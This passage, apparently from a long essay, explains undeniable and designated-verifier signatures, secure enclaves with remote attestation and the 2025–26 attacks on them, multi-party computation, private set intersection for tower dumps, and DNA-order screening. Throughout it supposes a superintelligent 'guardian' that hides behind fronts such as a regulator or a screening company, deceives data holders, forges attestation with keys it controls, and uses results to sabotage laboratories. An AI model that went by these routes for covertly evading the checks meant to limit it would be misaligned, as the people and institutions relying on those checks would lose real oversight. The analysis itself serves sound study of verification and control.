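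David Chaum and Hans van Antwerpen had proposed an alternative in 1989, the undeniable signature, which nobody can check without the signer's help. A software company could sign its programs this way and help only paying customers confirm that their copies are genuine. The name comes from a second protocol, in which the signer can prove that a signature is false. The signer has only a tiny chance of using it to disown a genuine signature.

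Powers of 2 modulo 23 can again show how this works. The company's secret is 7 and its public number is 2^7 = 13. To sign the message 8, it raises 8 to the secret power and gets 8^7 = 12 (mod 23). A customer then checks the signature as follows, in a simple version of the protocol that Jakobsson, in *Blackmailing using Undeniable Signatures*, sets out:

1. The customer picks two secret numbers, a = 2 and b = 3, and sends the challenge 12^2 × 13^3 = 3 (mod 23).
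2. The company uses its secret to find the number whose seventh power is 3, and replies with 6.
3. The customer calculates 8^2 × 2^3 = 6 (mod 23). This matches the reply, so the customer accepts the signature.

If the signature were false, the right reply would depend on a and b, which the company can't work out from the challenge, so it would have to guess. But the customer knows a and b and could have calculated the 6 alone, so a recording of the exchange proves nothing to anyone else.

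### Hidden parties behind the visible verifier

In 1991 Yvo Desmedt and Moti Yung described a way around this protection. Several people who don't trust one another can set the challenge together and send one member of the group to the signer. The signer sees only one customer, but the reply may convince the whole group.

Suppose the visible customer picks a = 1 and b = 1 and calculates 12 × 13 = 18 (mod 23), while a hidden partner picks a = 1 and b = 2 and calculates 12 × 13^2 = 4 (mod 23). Multiplying 18 by 4 gives 3 (mod 23), the same challenge as before. Neither person knows the other's numbers, so neither can work out the right reply alone. After the company replies with 6, the customer and partner reveal their numbers to each other, and both can check the reply.

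Chaum (1991), in *Some Weaknesses of “Weaknesses of Undeniable Signatures”*, objected that the cheaters could easily cheat one another. Anyone who learns all the secret numbers early can make up a valid-looking reply, even for a false signature, and pretend it came from the signer, so a hidden partner would have no reason to believe it.

Jakobsson repaired the attack in 1994 by having each participant commit to a share of the challenge before seeing the other shares, and having the visible verifier commit to the signer's reply before the others reveal their secret numbers. In Jakobsson's scenario, Eve uses the method to blackmail Alice, who has signed a damaging message. Eve recruits Alice's enemies as hidden verifiers and asks Alice to confirm her signature on a harmless message. The challenge is really for the damaging message, but Alice can't tell, because every challenge looks random.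 Eve can then threaten to release the remaining numbers, which would prove to all the enemies that Alice signed the damaging message. They can't find out what the message was until Eve releases those numbers.

*Distributed Provers* proposes a defence based on time. The signer requires a challenge that one person can compute in time T but that would take a group combining its secrets at least 2T, and rejects any challenge that arrives after 1.5T. This works only if the signer knows roughly how fast the other side's computers are. A signer who has never heard of the guardian would not know this and would probably set the limit for ordinary computers.

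### Proofs that convince only one person

Saeednia, Kremer and Markowitch, in *An Efficient Strong Designated Verifier Signature Scheme*, trace the weakness of undeniable signatures to the signer not knowing who they are proving anything to. Their example is a public tender. An agency wants signed offers so that it knows they are genuine, but it could show one firm's signed offer to the firm's rivals to push their prices down. The firm therefore wants to convince only the agency that its offer is genuine.

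*Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996) gives a way for the firm to convince the agency without letting the agency convince a rival. The firm proves that "either this offer is ours, or we know the agency's secret key". The agency knows that it has kept its key secret and did not write the proof, so it concludes that the offer is the firm's. A rival who sees the proof can't draw that conclusion, because the agency could have used its key to forge it. Showing the rival the key would only confirm that the agency was able to do so.

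To see how the forgery works, suppose the firm is proving that it knows the secret exponent 7 behind its public number 13, and the agency's secret key is 4, with public key 2^4 = 16. The firm first chooses an extra number w and a random number r, and seals w in a digital envelope, c = 2^w × 16^r (mod 23). It then picks a commitment as usual and hashes it together with c. The challenge it must answer is the hash plus w. The firm can't change w after seeing the hash, so it can't control the challenge.

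The agency can, because its secret key allows it to reopen the envelope with a different number inside. It can therefore forge the firm's proof without knowing the 7:

1. It chooses the challenge 3 and the response 4, then works backwards to the commitment 9, as a simulator would.
2. It makes the envelope c = 2 without deciding what is in it.
3. It hashes the envelope and the commitment. Suppose the result is 8.
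4. It needs 8 + w = 3 (mod 11), so w has to be 6.
5. Using its secret key, it calculates that r must be 7, because 2^6 × 16^7 = 2 (mod 23). The envelope now appears to have contained 6 from the start.

The forgery passes every check a genuine proof would. The firm can't cheat this way because the last step requires the agency's key.

The rival doubts the proof only because the agency had a chance to forge it. Saeednia and colleagues note that a rival would believe the proof if it thought the agency too honest to forge one, or if it intercepted the proof before the agency had seen it. A hidden guardian tapping the firm's line would intercept proofs this way. The remedy is a "strong" version, in which the firm encrypts the proof or the check requires the agency's secret key. Anyone can then make up numbers that only the agency can tell from a real proof.

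Whether the verifier must be known therefore depends partly on what the prover wants. A firm that publishes an ordinary hashed proof lets any reader check it, including readers the firm has never heard of. If the firm uses a designated-verifier proof, it must know whose key to use. Other readers then get no cryptographic evidence, but they may have other evidence. For example, a guardian that watched the agency closely enough to know that it never forges proofs would believe the firm's offer was genuine.

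### A guardian behind a front

Naming the verifier gives no protection if somebody else controls it. Jakobsson and colleagues exclude attacks in which someone fully controls Bob, the intended verifier, because such an attacker "has become Bob".

Milder forms of control can be enough to defeat deniability. In *Online-Untransferable Signatures*, Liskov and Micali consider a job candidate who only relays messages between the university offering her a job and a second university that wants to know whether the offer is real. Their defence assumes that the candidate and the second university weren't yet colluding when she registered her key. Vaudenay shows that a verifier can also defeat deniability with tamper-proof hardware, which might hold the verifier's key but be unable to forge anything with it.

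A hidden guardian could obtain proofs by acting through a front. Suppose it secretly steers the regulator that licenses laboratories, and the regulator starts asking every laboratory for a monthly proof that its orders included nothing on a list of dangerous materials. The guardian can now choose the question, get fresh proofs and demand proofs that nobody else wanted. It is still limited to questions a regulator could plausibly ask, and it may have to invent reasons for them. The cryptography still protects the rest of each order as well as it would if the regulator were independent.

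The laboratory has agreed to prove one fact to a regulator, and it can check that its proof revealed nothing else. It may also expect the regulator to share the results with the police or a minister. But it hasn't agreed to let a guardian have them. If the regulator said the results would affect only licences, and the guardian uses them to choose which laboratories to sabotage, the laboratory's consent doesn't cover that use.

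The deception also weakens the technical limit. A laboratory can count a regulator's questions and refuse to answer too many. But the guardian might also steer the tax office and the customs service. Ten questions from each of the three might not worry anyone, even though the thirty answers together could reveal the exact value of an order. If the laboratory knew that all the answers went to the same guardian, it could insist on a limit for the total.

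## Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A zero-knowledge proof limits what the watcher sees because the records stay with whoever holds them. With a secure enclave, the records go to a protected area of the processor in the watcher's computer, which is meant to keep them secret even from the computer's owner. The watcher sees only the output of the program in the enclave.

Enclaves suit large searches because they run ordinary programs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of enclaves on AI chips, reports that NVIDIA's first commercial version ran heavy computation at close to normal speed, though moving data in and out slowed it down. Zero-knowledge proofs of computations that large take far longer. But someone who sends records to an enclave can't see what code it is running, so they rely on remote attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the code.

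### One session, step by step

Suppose a laboratory supplier is willing to let an open guardian search its orders for combinations of materials that could help someone make a pathogen. The supplier wants the guardian to learn the numbers of the matching orders and nothing about the rest. The guardian writes a search program, publishes it and runs it on a rented server. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency, describes most of the steps that follow:

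1. The server loads the program into an enclave. From then on, the processor encrypts whatever the enclave writes to the server's memory and decrypts it only inside the enclave, so the server's administrators see scrambled data.
2. The processor computes a hash of the loaded program. Changing one character of the program would produce a completely different hash.
3. The supplier's computer, which acts as the checker, sends a random number that it has never used before.
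4. The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one to itself. The processor then signs a report containing the program's hash, the random number, the enclave's public key, and details such as the version of the processor's built-in software. It signs with a key that the hardware protects and that the chip maker has certified.
5. The supplier's computer checks the signature and the maker's certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it just sent, and compares the hash with that of the published program.
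6. If everything matches, the supplier encrypts its orders with the enclave's public key and sends them. The program searches the orders and outputs the numbers of those that match.

The random number shows that the report is new. Without it, the guardian could reuse a months-old report, made before someone found a flaw that exposes the enclave's private key. The public key ensures that only the enclave described in the report can read the orders. Otherwise the guardian could show the supplier a genuine report from one machine and receive the orders on another.

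According to an article in the computing magazine ACM Queue, attestation authenticates an enclave's initial configuration. If the published program lets its operator add code later, the operator can add code that copies every order, and the hash will still match. The supplier can discover such a weakness only by examining the program.

The program can also cap the number of searches, but it has to keep the count where the guardian can't reset it by restarting the server.

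### Whom the supplier has to trust

Chip makers sell enclaves and attestation as "confidential computing", and often present them as a way to use a computer without trusting its owner. Users still have to trust several other parties, which *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) calls a fundamental challenge of the technology.

The supplier has to trust the chip maker, because anyone with a copy of a certified key can sign a report about an enclave that doesn't exist. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) explains that AMD's processors sign with a key that AMD puts in each chip when making it, while Intel's newer enclaves depend on a key that Intel's own certificate authority manages. Neither design protects the supplier from the maker. ANSSI's list of possible attackers includes the manufacturer, anyone in its supply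 chain who can copy the keys, and anyone with enough power to coerce suppliers. Confidential computing isn't designed to withstand any of them, and a superintelligent guardian might well have enough power to coerce suppliers.

The supplier also has to trust whoever reviewed the program. A matching hash shows that the enclave is running the published program, but somebody must still read that program and decide whether it outputs only order numbers. This is easiest when the program is short. Some enclaves hold only the sensitive part of a program, and others hold a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. ANSSI expects most future development to go into the larger kind, which is easier for programmers to use but contains far more code to review. Cloud companies often add their own software to these larger enclaves, and the signed report may not cover all of it.

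Finally, it has to trust whoever can physically reach the server, because the makers explicitly do not claim that their enclaves protect against physical attacks. If customers fear that a cloud company will target them, ANSSI therefore advises them to choose a company they trust or use their own hardware. It judges the technology "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks, but still recommends enclaves as an extra layer of defence.

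Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes an enclave as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. In the example, a cloud company runs the chip, a maker such as Intel secures it, and the supplier controls the orders. The supplier is protected only if the guardian has no hold over the cloud company or the maker.

### What users can check in current systems

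The messaging service Signal uses enclaves for a task rather like the guardian's search. When a new user wants to know which of their contacts are on Signal, an enclave looks for matches. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a practitioner's blog that is otherwise critical of confidential computing, praises Signal for building systems in which its own servers can't see who is contacting whom.

Apple has applied the same idea to AI on a much larger scale. Its *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. The phone does the supplier's job in step 5 automatically. It encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. Apple can add entries to that log but can't remove one without detection. The servers have no remote login for administrators and can't load new code while running.

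Phone owners rely on outside researchers to compare Apple's software with the log and look for faults. Apple publishes the software for this purpose, but allows itself up to 90 days after logging a version to do so. A phone may therefore accept software for weeks before any outsider can examine it.

Apple also guards against physical attack. It makes detailed images of each server's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, an outside observer monitors further checks. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the phone's address. As a result, someone who broke into a single server could read only a small share of requests and couldn't choose whose.

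In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, NVIDIA's AI chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that, for components that could leak data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps a permanent, checkable list of all the Google hardware in the system. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google wrote open-source software for the layer beneath the enclaves, so that outsiders can inspect that too. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over a summer preview.

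Google's own service gave outsiders less to check when it launched in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a chain of servers that verify one another before passing on a user's data, but they check the results against reference values internal to Google. Google published hashes of the programs and commissioned a review by the security firm NCC Group (2025), which examined selected parts, including the source code of the server that receives requests. Pixel owners can see when their phone has used the service. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence itself in later releases.

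Businesses can rent similar protection for their own AI models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a server in which an Intel processor signs a report about the customer's virtual machine and an NVIDIA chip signs another about itself. The NVIDIA chip releases the session keys only after the checks succeed. Large models need several such chips, connected by a switch that the cloud company manages. According to *The Serialized Bridge*, the customer can check that the chips are in confidential mode, but attestation doesn't yet cover the software that manages the switch or the routes the data takes through it.

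### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, researchers published three cheap attacks on enclaves, all of which required physical access to the server. A group at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap, then extended it to newer machines as TEE.fail. Researchers at KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham developed Battering RAM. The equipment maker Keysight (2025) put the cost of the devices behind WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

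| Attack | Machines affected | What it exposed | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel servers with an older type of memory | The key that signs attestation reports, from a machine with fully trusted status | Up to $1,000 (Keysight) |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with the same older memory | Data in protected memory | Under €50 (KU Leuven) |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with newer memory | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and signing keys from inside a protected AMD virtual machine | Under $1,000 (Chuang and colleagues) |

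Leaking an attestation key is worse than leaking the data in one enclave, because anyone who has the key can sign a report that the approved program is running in a genuine enclave when there is no enclave. The supplier's checks in step 5 will all still succeed. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the WireTap researchers extracted such a key within 45 minutes.

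Chuang and colleagues used stolen keys against deployed services. They showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, which helps assemble transactions for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, could profit from customers' secrets without being detected. They also ran AI programs without protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from an NVIDIA chip in another computer as their own.

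A third target, the Secret cryptocurrency network, kept a copy of its master key in an enclave on every participating machine, so the researchers needed to break into only one machine to obtain it. A guardian that ran thousands of enclaves with a shared key would have the same weakness.

The makers did not treat these attacks as faults in their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection, and Chuang and colleagues report the same position from AMD. SecurityWeek described both companies as apparently unconcerned about Battering RAM because it requires access to the machine. The companies had used software updates to fix an earlier attack, BadRAM, which used $10 of equipment. But Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no update could change how its current processors encrypt memory.

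Some services have responded by checking where a server is. Others plan to accept only specific processors that they know are in secure buildings. Both measures partly remove the appeal of enclaves, which was that customers didn't need to know or trust whoever had the machine. The supplier now has good reason to ask who has the machine before it sends its orders.

Two attacks published in 2026 need no physical access. One, TDXRay, lets a malicious cloud host infer sensitive data from protected virtual machines. Intel's response, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), says programmers can prevent this by following Intel's guidance when they write the software inside the enclave.

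*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on the first AMD processors to offer the company's current type of enclave. The researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind the chip's attestation keys. AMD had tied those keys to the version of the chip's built-in software so that an outdated machine couldn't pass for an updated one. Someone with the root secret can get around this by producing the key for any version.

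### What an enclave does for a hidden guardian

Suppose a hidden guardian has secretly copied the supplier's database, but runs its search inside an enclave and looks only at the numbers of matching orders. The processor will sign a valid report, but only the guardian will receive it. Nobody else compares the hash or withholds the orders until it matches, so the guardian can run a different program tomorrow or open its own copy of the database. The enclave might protect the orders from hackers, but it doesn't restrain the guardian any more than a private promise would.

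A hidden guardian could do better by acting through a front, such as a company that screens orders for biosecurity risks. The company would publish the screening program and invite suppliers to check the enclave. The attestation report identifies the program and the processor but not who will read the results, so the suppliers would enforce a limit on a guardian they had never heard of. This is another exception to step 2 of the argument for an open guardian.

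The physical attacks make that limit less reliable than the suppliers would think. If they believe they are dealing with a small company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, they may reasonably conclude that nobody involved would tamper with the hardware. They would probably reconsider if they knew a superintelligence was behind the company. The suppliers can check the hash without knowing who is watching, but they need to know who is watching to judge properly whether to trust it.

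As with the laboratory regulator, the cover story limits what the guardian can ask. A biosecurity company could not plausibly publish a program that searches for purchases of the equipment needed to build a rival AI.

### When the guardian owns the hardware

An open guardian can explain what it is looking for, and suppliers can demand changes to the program before they send anything. Suppliers also know who they are dealing with and can take precautions. But a superintelligent guardian may well design its own chips and build its own data centres. It could then keep a copy of every attestation key and sign false reports about which program it is running. Those reports would pass the suppliers' checks, so suppliers would still have to trust the guardian.

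A milder version of this problem already exists in Apple's original system. *PCC* (2024), an assessment by the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple designed the processors, wrote the software and ran the servers. But to cheat, it would presumably need help from employees, any of whom might talk, and it would risk lawsuits and lost customers. A guardian might need no employees and have little to fear from courts.

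Buying the chips from an independent maker would help, since the guardian wouldn't have the keys from the start. But that wouldn't be enough if the guardian kept the chips in its own building. Researchers have extracted keys with less than $1,000 of equipment, and a superintelligence could presumably do so more easily. The chips would also need to be kept by someone other than the guardian.

The obvious place for an enclave is on a server in the supplier's building. The guardian would send its program there, and the supplier would control who could touch the machine and what left it. The supplier would hardly need the enclave to protect its orders, because it could run the program itself and send back only the answer. The enclave would mostly protect the guardian's secrets from the supplier. The guardian might not want to reveal which combinations of materials it considers dangerous, since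 the list could help someone make a pathogen or avoid detection.

That secrecy makes the supplier's job harder. ANSSI notes that an enclave must start with unencrypted code but can then fetch encrypted material. The guardian could therefore publish the search program and send the list of combinations encrypted. But a secret list might instead contain a journalist's name, and the published program would then report every order the journalist had placed. The supplier could insist that the program search only for materials and refuse to return more than, say, ten orders a month. It could also ask a few reviewers to read the list and sign its hash, and have the program reject any list without their signatures. The supplier would then depend on those reviewers, so it would matter whether the guardian had chosen them.

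Requiring reports from two independent makers, as Apple does in Google's data centres, prevents the guardian from succeeding by corrupting only one of them, provided the reports are certain to come from the same machine. TEE.fail describes passing both Intel's and NVIDIA's checks after stealing only Intel's key, by using a genuine NVIDIA report from another machine. A public list of approved hardware that shows which chips belong together would make this harder.

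None of this helps if the guardian can influence the chip makers. ACM Queue (2020) describes attacks that change a chip's physical layout, and says that defending against them involves securing the whole manufacturing chain. Using chips made before the guardian existed would avoid this problem, but people have had more time to find flaws in older chips. The AMD processors that lost their root secret in 2026 were the first of their kind, and Unmitigated Risk argues more generally that such hardware stays trustworthy for only a limited time. A supplier that used an old chip would have to keep it locked away and let the guardian interact with it only through the published program.

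The arrangement also covers only the machine it runs on, so the signed report can't show that the guardian has no other copy of the orders. It is harder to set up when the guardian needs to combine records from several suppliers. Somebody could buy one ingredient from each of three companies without any of them seeing the dangerous combination. Competing suppliers would be reluctant to send their customers' orders to a server in a rival's building. They would need either a host that they all trusted and the guardian didn't control, or a way to search their records together without putting them all on one machine.

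## Joint computation by data holders on records they keep secret

Competing suppliers can use secure multi-party computation to search their combined records without showing them to each other or putting them on one machine. The parties are usually companies or agencies that already hold the records. The people described in the records take no part in the computation and may never learn that it happened.

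### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Suppose suppliers A, B and C want to know how much of an ingredient they have sold to one customer between them. A sold 20 grams, B sold 35 and C sold 10, but none of them wants to tell the others its figure. They can use a method called secret sharing. Each supplier splits its figure into three random-looking shares whose total ends in that figure. For example, A's shares add up to 220, and the last two digits are 20. Each supplier keeps one share and gives one to each of the others:

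| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure, 20 | 71 | 64 | 85 |
| B's figure, 35 | 12 | 90 | 33 |
| C's figure, 10 | 48 | 7 | 55 |
| Last two digits of the column's total | 31 | 61 | 73 |

Each supplier adds up its own column and announces the last two digits of the sum. The three announced numbers add up to 165, and the last two digits give the customer's total purchase, 65 grams.

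Before the announcements, B knows only one of A's shares, 64, and can infer nothing from it because the two missing shares could bring the total to any figure. Afterwards, B and C could pool their own sales figures, subtract them from 65 and learn that A sold 20. No protocol can prevent this, because A's figure follows from the answer and what B and C already know.

Multiplying and comparing numbers takes more messages, but in principle the suppliers could run any program this way. The customer takes no part in the calculation, but any supplier can stop it by refusing to announce its total.

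### The High Country Bandits

In 2010 the FBI was looking for two men, nicknamed the High Country Bandits, who were robbing rural banks. Security cameras hadn't captured their faces, but a witness had seen one of them using a phone. As Lux recounts in *Privacy in the Dumps* (2020), the FBI asked phone companies for "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a tower during a given period. The lists covered four robberies and contained about 150,000 numbers. Only two numbers, the robbers' own, were on the lists for all four robberies.

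The FBI then had the phone numbers of about 150,000 other people. The ACLU's *Cell Tower Dumps*, written when the civil-liberties group requested government records on tower dumps, says that nobody outside the agencies knew what they did with such data. Tower dumps were already common. A congressional inquiry found that phone companies received at least 9,000 requests for them in 2012.

The FBI needed help only from the phone companies and got none from the robbers or the bystanders. It wanted only the phone numbers that appeared on every list, but it received the rest of the lists as well.

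### Finding the overlap without reading the lists

In *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014) proposed a way to reveal only the numbers that appear on every list, a task known as private set intersection. Their method relies on encryption that several agencies can apply in any order with the same result.

Remainders after division by 23 can illustrate it again. The number 2 stands for someone's phone number. Each agency encrypts a number by raising it to the power of a secret exponent, which is 3 for the first agency and 5 for the second. If the first agency goes first, 2 becomes 2^3 = 8, and then 8^5 = 16 (mod 23). If the second goes first, 2 becomes 2^5 = 9 (mod 23), and then 9^3 = 16 (mod 23), so the order doesn't matter.

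Suppose phones 2, 3 and 13 were near one robbery and phones 2, 6 and 9 were near another. After both agencies have encrypted both lists, the first is 16, 12, 18 and the second is 16, 8, 6. The agencies can see from the shared 16 that one phone was near both robberies, though nobody has decrypted anything.

To identify the phone, each agency must undo its own encryption. Working modulo 23, the first raises 16 to the power 4 and gets 9, and the second raises 9 to the power 9 and gets 2. These powers work because 3 × 4 and 5 × 9 both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. Neither agency can recover the number alone, but anyone with both exponents can do it in one step, since 16^3 = 2 (mod 23), and can decrypt the rest of both lists the same way.

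This encryption always turns a given phone number into the same result. If phone companies stored their records like this, anyone with access to the store could follow a phone from tower to tower without knowing its number. The stored records therefore use another kind of encryption, called ElGamal, which mixes in a new random number each time, so that two records of the same phone look unrelated. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, summarise how the agencies convert one kind into the other:

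1. A repository holds the lists of phone numbers, encrypted with the ElGamal public keys of all the agencies. The agencies agree on which lists to compare, and each picks a temporary secret exponent.
2. The first agency removes its ElGamal layer from every record, applies its temporary exponent, and passes the records on. The other agencies' layers still hide the phone numbers.
3. The other agencies do the same in turn. Each phone number now has only the temporary exponents on it, so records of the same phone match.
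4. The agencies count the records that appear in every list. If there are far more than they expected, any agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can read the results until all of them agree on a narrower warrant.
5. Otherwise, they decrypt the matching records and no others, then delete their temporary keys.

The conversion can also be shown with small numbers. Suppose the two agencies have the ElGamal keys 4 and 6, which makes their joint public key 2^(4 + 6) = 12 (mod 23). To encrypt a phone number p, a phone company picks a random number r and stores the pair 2^r and p × 12^r, both mod 23. For phone number 2, r = 3 gives the pair (8, 6), and r = 5 gives (9, 13).

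An agency removes its layer by raising the first number of the pair to the power of its key and dividing the second number by the result. It then raises both numbers to the power of its temporary exponent. The two unrelated-looking records end up the same:

| | Record from the first robbery | Record from the second robbery |
|---|---|---|
| In the repository | (8, 6) | (9, 13) |
| After the first agency (key 4, exponent 3) | (6, 4) | (16, 9) |
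| After the second agency (key 6, exponent 5), second number only | 16 | 16 |

The 2014 software took 116.2 minutes to process 150,000 records, about as many as in the Bandits case. By 2016 Segal and colleagues had cut this to 10.5 minutes, mainly by processing many records at once on better computers. Either time would be short enough for an investigation that lasts days.

The protocol protects bystanders only under conditions that *Privacy-Preserving Lawful Contact Chaining*, by Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, sets out for a related search. At least one agency must refuse to collude with the others, no phone company may collude with an agency, and everyone must follow the protocol. If all the agencies collude, the public has no more protection than it does today. Segal and colleagues tested the system with three agencies, one for each branch of government. They acknowledge that a rogue agent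 could alter records to incriminate somebody, and suggest that zero-knowledge proofs might prevent this.

Their "openness principle" also requires any process that uses private information about people who aren't under suspicion to follow published laws that citizens can challenge. The details of an investigation may stay secret, and cryptographers have also worked on public proofs that secret warrants were lawful. The openness principle is about democracy, and the encryption would work just as well without it.

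Publicity is useful in practice, though, because it lets outsiders check that the agencies really are separate. Feigenbaum and Ford, in *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, call on surveillance agencies to "come out of the shadows" and use published software in arrangements that anyone can verify. They accept that many people think agencies will never agree. Critics have told them that a compliant court could set the limit on matches so high that the agencies could decrypt everything. Feigenbaum and Ford concede that this describes how surveillance works now, but argue that voters could demand something better.

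### Following calls from phone to phone

In 2016 Segal and colleagues extended the approach to contact chaining, in which investigators find the phones a suspect's phone has been in contact with, then those phones' contacts, and so on. If everyone has 30 contacts, three steps reach about 27,000 people, and hardly any of them will have anything to do with the crime. No phone company can do the whole search alone, because each has records only of calls to or from its own customers.

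The warrant names the suspect's phone, the number of steps to search, and the largest number of contacts a phone may have before the search stops there. If the suspect calls a local pizza restaurant, everyone else who has recently called it is only two steps from the suspect. The contact limit keeps those customers out of the results, though the restaurant's own number is still included.

The search then proceeds as follows:

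1. The agencies encrypt the suspect's number so that only the suspect's phone company can read it. All the agencies sign the request, and the company ignores any request that lacks a signature.
2. The company decrypts the number, encrypts it again with all the agencies' keys, and returns it for the list of results.
3. The company also looks up the suspect's contacts. It encrypts each contact's number for the company that serves that contact, and sends these to the agencies, which can't read them.
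4. The agencies forward each encrypted number to the right company, which repeats steps 2 and 3 until the search has gone as far as the warrant allows.

At the end, the agencies have a list of encrypted numbers, which they can compare with a tower dump or another suspect's contacts using the earlier protocol. Segal and colleagues simulated three agencies and four phone companies using data on 1.6 million users of a Slovak social network. A three-step search that produced 27,338 encrypted numbers took 110 seconds. The phone companies did almost all the computing, using about 58 milliseconds of processor time per number, compared with 2 for the agencies. Real phone companies have far larger databases, so their times could differ.

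The phone companies also learn which of their customers the search reached, so they would notice if the agencies began to search on a much larger scale. Segal and colleagues describe a possible variation that would make the investigation more secret, but the companies would no longer see which customers the search reached.

### Whether courts would accept an encrypted search

American courts are still deciding whether investigators may search everyone's records to find a few suspects. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location history from a third party, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). In August federal judge Carlton Reeves of Mississippi ruled that no warrant can authorise a tower dump, according to Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost*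 (2026).

In the Mississippi case, the government's second application sought something similar to the output of private set intersection. It covered six locations for 10 to 30 minutes each, and only phones that had connected at two or more of them. According to Court Watch's *DOJ Denied Yet Again*, the magistrate judge who first considered it objected that the government would still obtain everyone's data and search it to find those phones. Encryption would partly address this objection, since the agencies could never read the other phones' numbers.

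Reeves' objection is harder to meet. He pointed out that phone companies would have to search all their records to find the overlap, and that narrowing the results afterwards couldn't justify such a search. The encrypted protocol also processes every record, so a court that followed his reasoning might well reject it too. But the ruling binds no other court, and judges elsewhere disagree about whether a tower dump is a search. Court Watch's *Judge Rules Tower Dumps Search Inherently Unconstitutional* reports that investigators were still using ordinary tower dumps in 2025, when federal agents used one to identify a man accused of robbing gun stores.

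### Estonia's tax-fraud prototype

The Estonian tax board considered using secure multi-party computation on company accounts from across the country. In 2013 it estimated that fraud and avoidance were costing more than €220 million a year in value-added tax. The government proposed that companies report their invoices so that the board could compare what sellers and buyers declared. Estonia's president blocked the law, partly because it would have created a database of nearly all the country's business secrets.

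In *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*, Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues describe a prototype meant to remove that objection. Each company's software would split every figure into shares, much as the three suppliers did, and send them to three servers. The tax board, the Estonian Traders Association and a state registry centre under the Ministry of Justice would each run one. The servers would jointly calculate a risk score for each company, and only the tax board would see the scores. It could then ask for the detailed records of suspicious companies.

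One test compares what the buyer and seller in each trading relationship declare. If a seller declares €8,000 of sales to a buyer, and the buyer claims €10,000 of purchases from that seller, one of them has probably misreported. The prototype flags the buyer and marks its trading partners as potentially risky. The companies are both watched parties and data holders, so a company can lie about its own invoices, but it can't control what its trading partners declare.

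Bogdanov and colleagues estimated that the system would take ten days to process a month of data (roughly 50 million transactions) on about €20,000 of hardware. The tax board was used to processing returns in three days. The researchers expected to make the prototype about ten times faster, so speed was probably a temporary problem.

The tax board's analysts were more concerned about secrecy. Efficient systems of this kind required every server's operator to know what the servers were calculating, so the board would have had to agree on its fraud tests with the Traders Association, which represents the companies it was checking. The board accepted that the cryptography gave better protection than existing methods. But after the president let a revised law pass, the board went ahead with an unencrypted system, due to start in late 2014. In 2015 it supplied real income-tax records to a system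 built with the same software, for a study of whether students who work are less likely to graduate on time.

A guardian that wanted several companies to run this kind of search would have the same problem as the tax board, because it would have to tell them what to search for.

### Screening DNA orders

Researchers order custom DNA from specialist companies, and someone could use the same service to obtain the parts of a dangerous virus. SecureDNA screens these orders and is designed to keep secret both the orders and the list of hazards it checks them against. The orders may contain trade secrets, and the list could help someone evade screening or draw attention to a newly discovered threat.

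Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, explain how the system compares the two:

1. The synthesis company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 DNA letters long.
2. It disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to a group of computers called keyservers.
3. The keyservers apply a secret key to the disguised piece and send it back.
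4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a scrambled version of the piece that depends on the key.
5. It sends the scrambled piece to a database of hazards scrambled with the same key. The database server looks for exact matches and tells the company whether to accept or refuse the order.

Steps 2 to 4 can use the same arithmetic as the phone records, again mod 23. Suppose the piece is 2, the disguise is the exponent 5, and the key is 3. The company sends 2^5 = 9, and the keyservers return 9^3 = 16. The company removes the disguise by calculating 16^9 = 8, which is 2^3. It now has the piece scrambled with the key, but hasn't learned the key or shown anyone the piece.

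If scrambling required no key, anyone could scramble every likely sequence in advance and look up the results. The keyservers prevent this by limiting how many pieces they process. They also split the key among themselves. In one example, any three of five keyservers can do the calculation together without reassembling the key. They replace their shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, so an attacker would have to control three of them at the same time to steal the key.

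Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million DNA letters that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It would have refused 0.41% of the genes. All of these closely resembled the hazards they matched, so none was a random false alarm.

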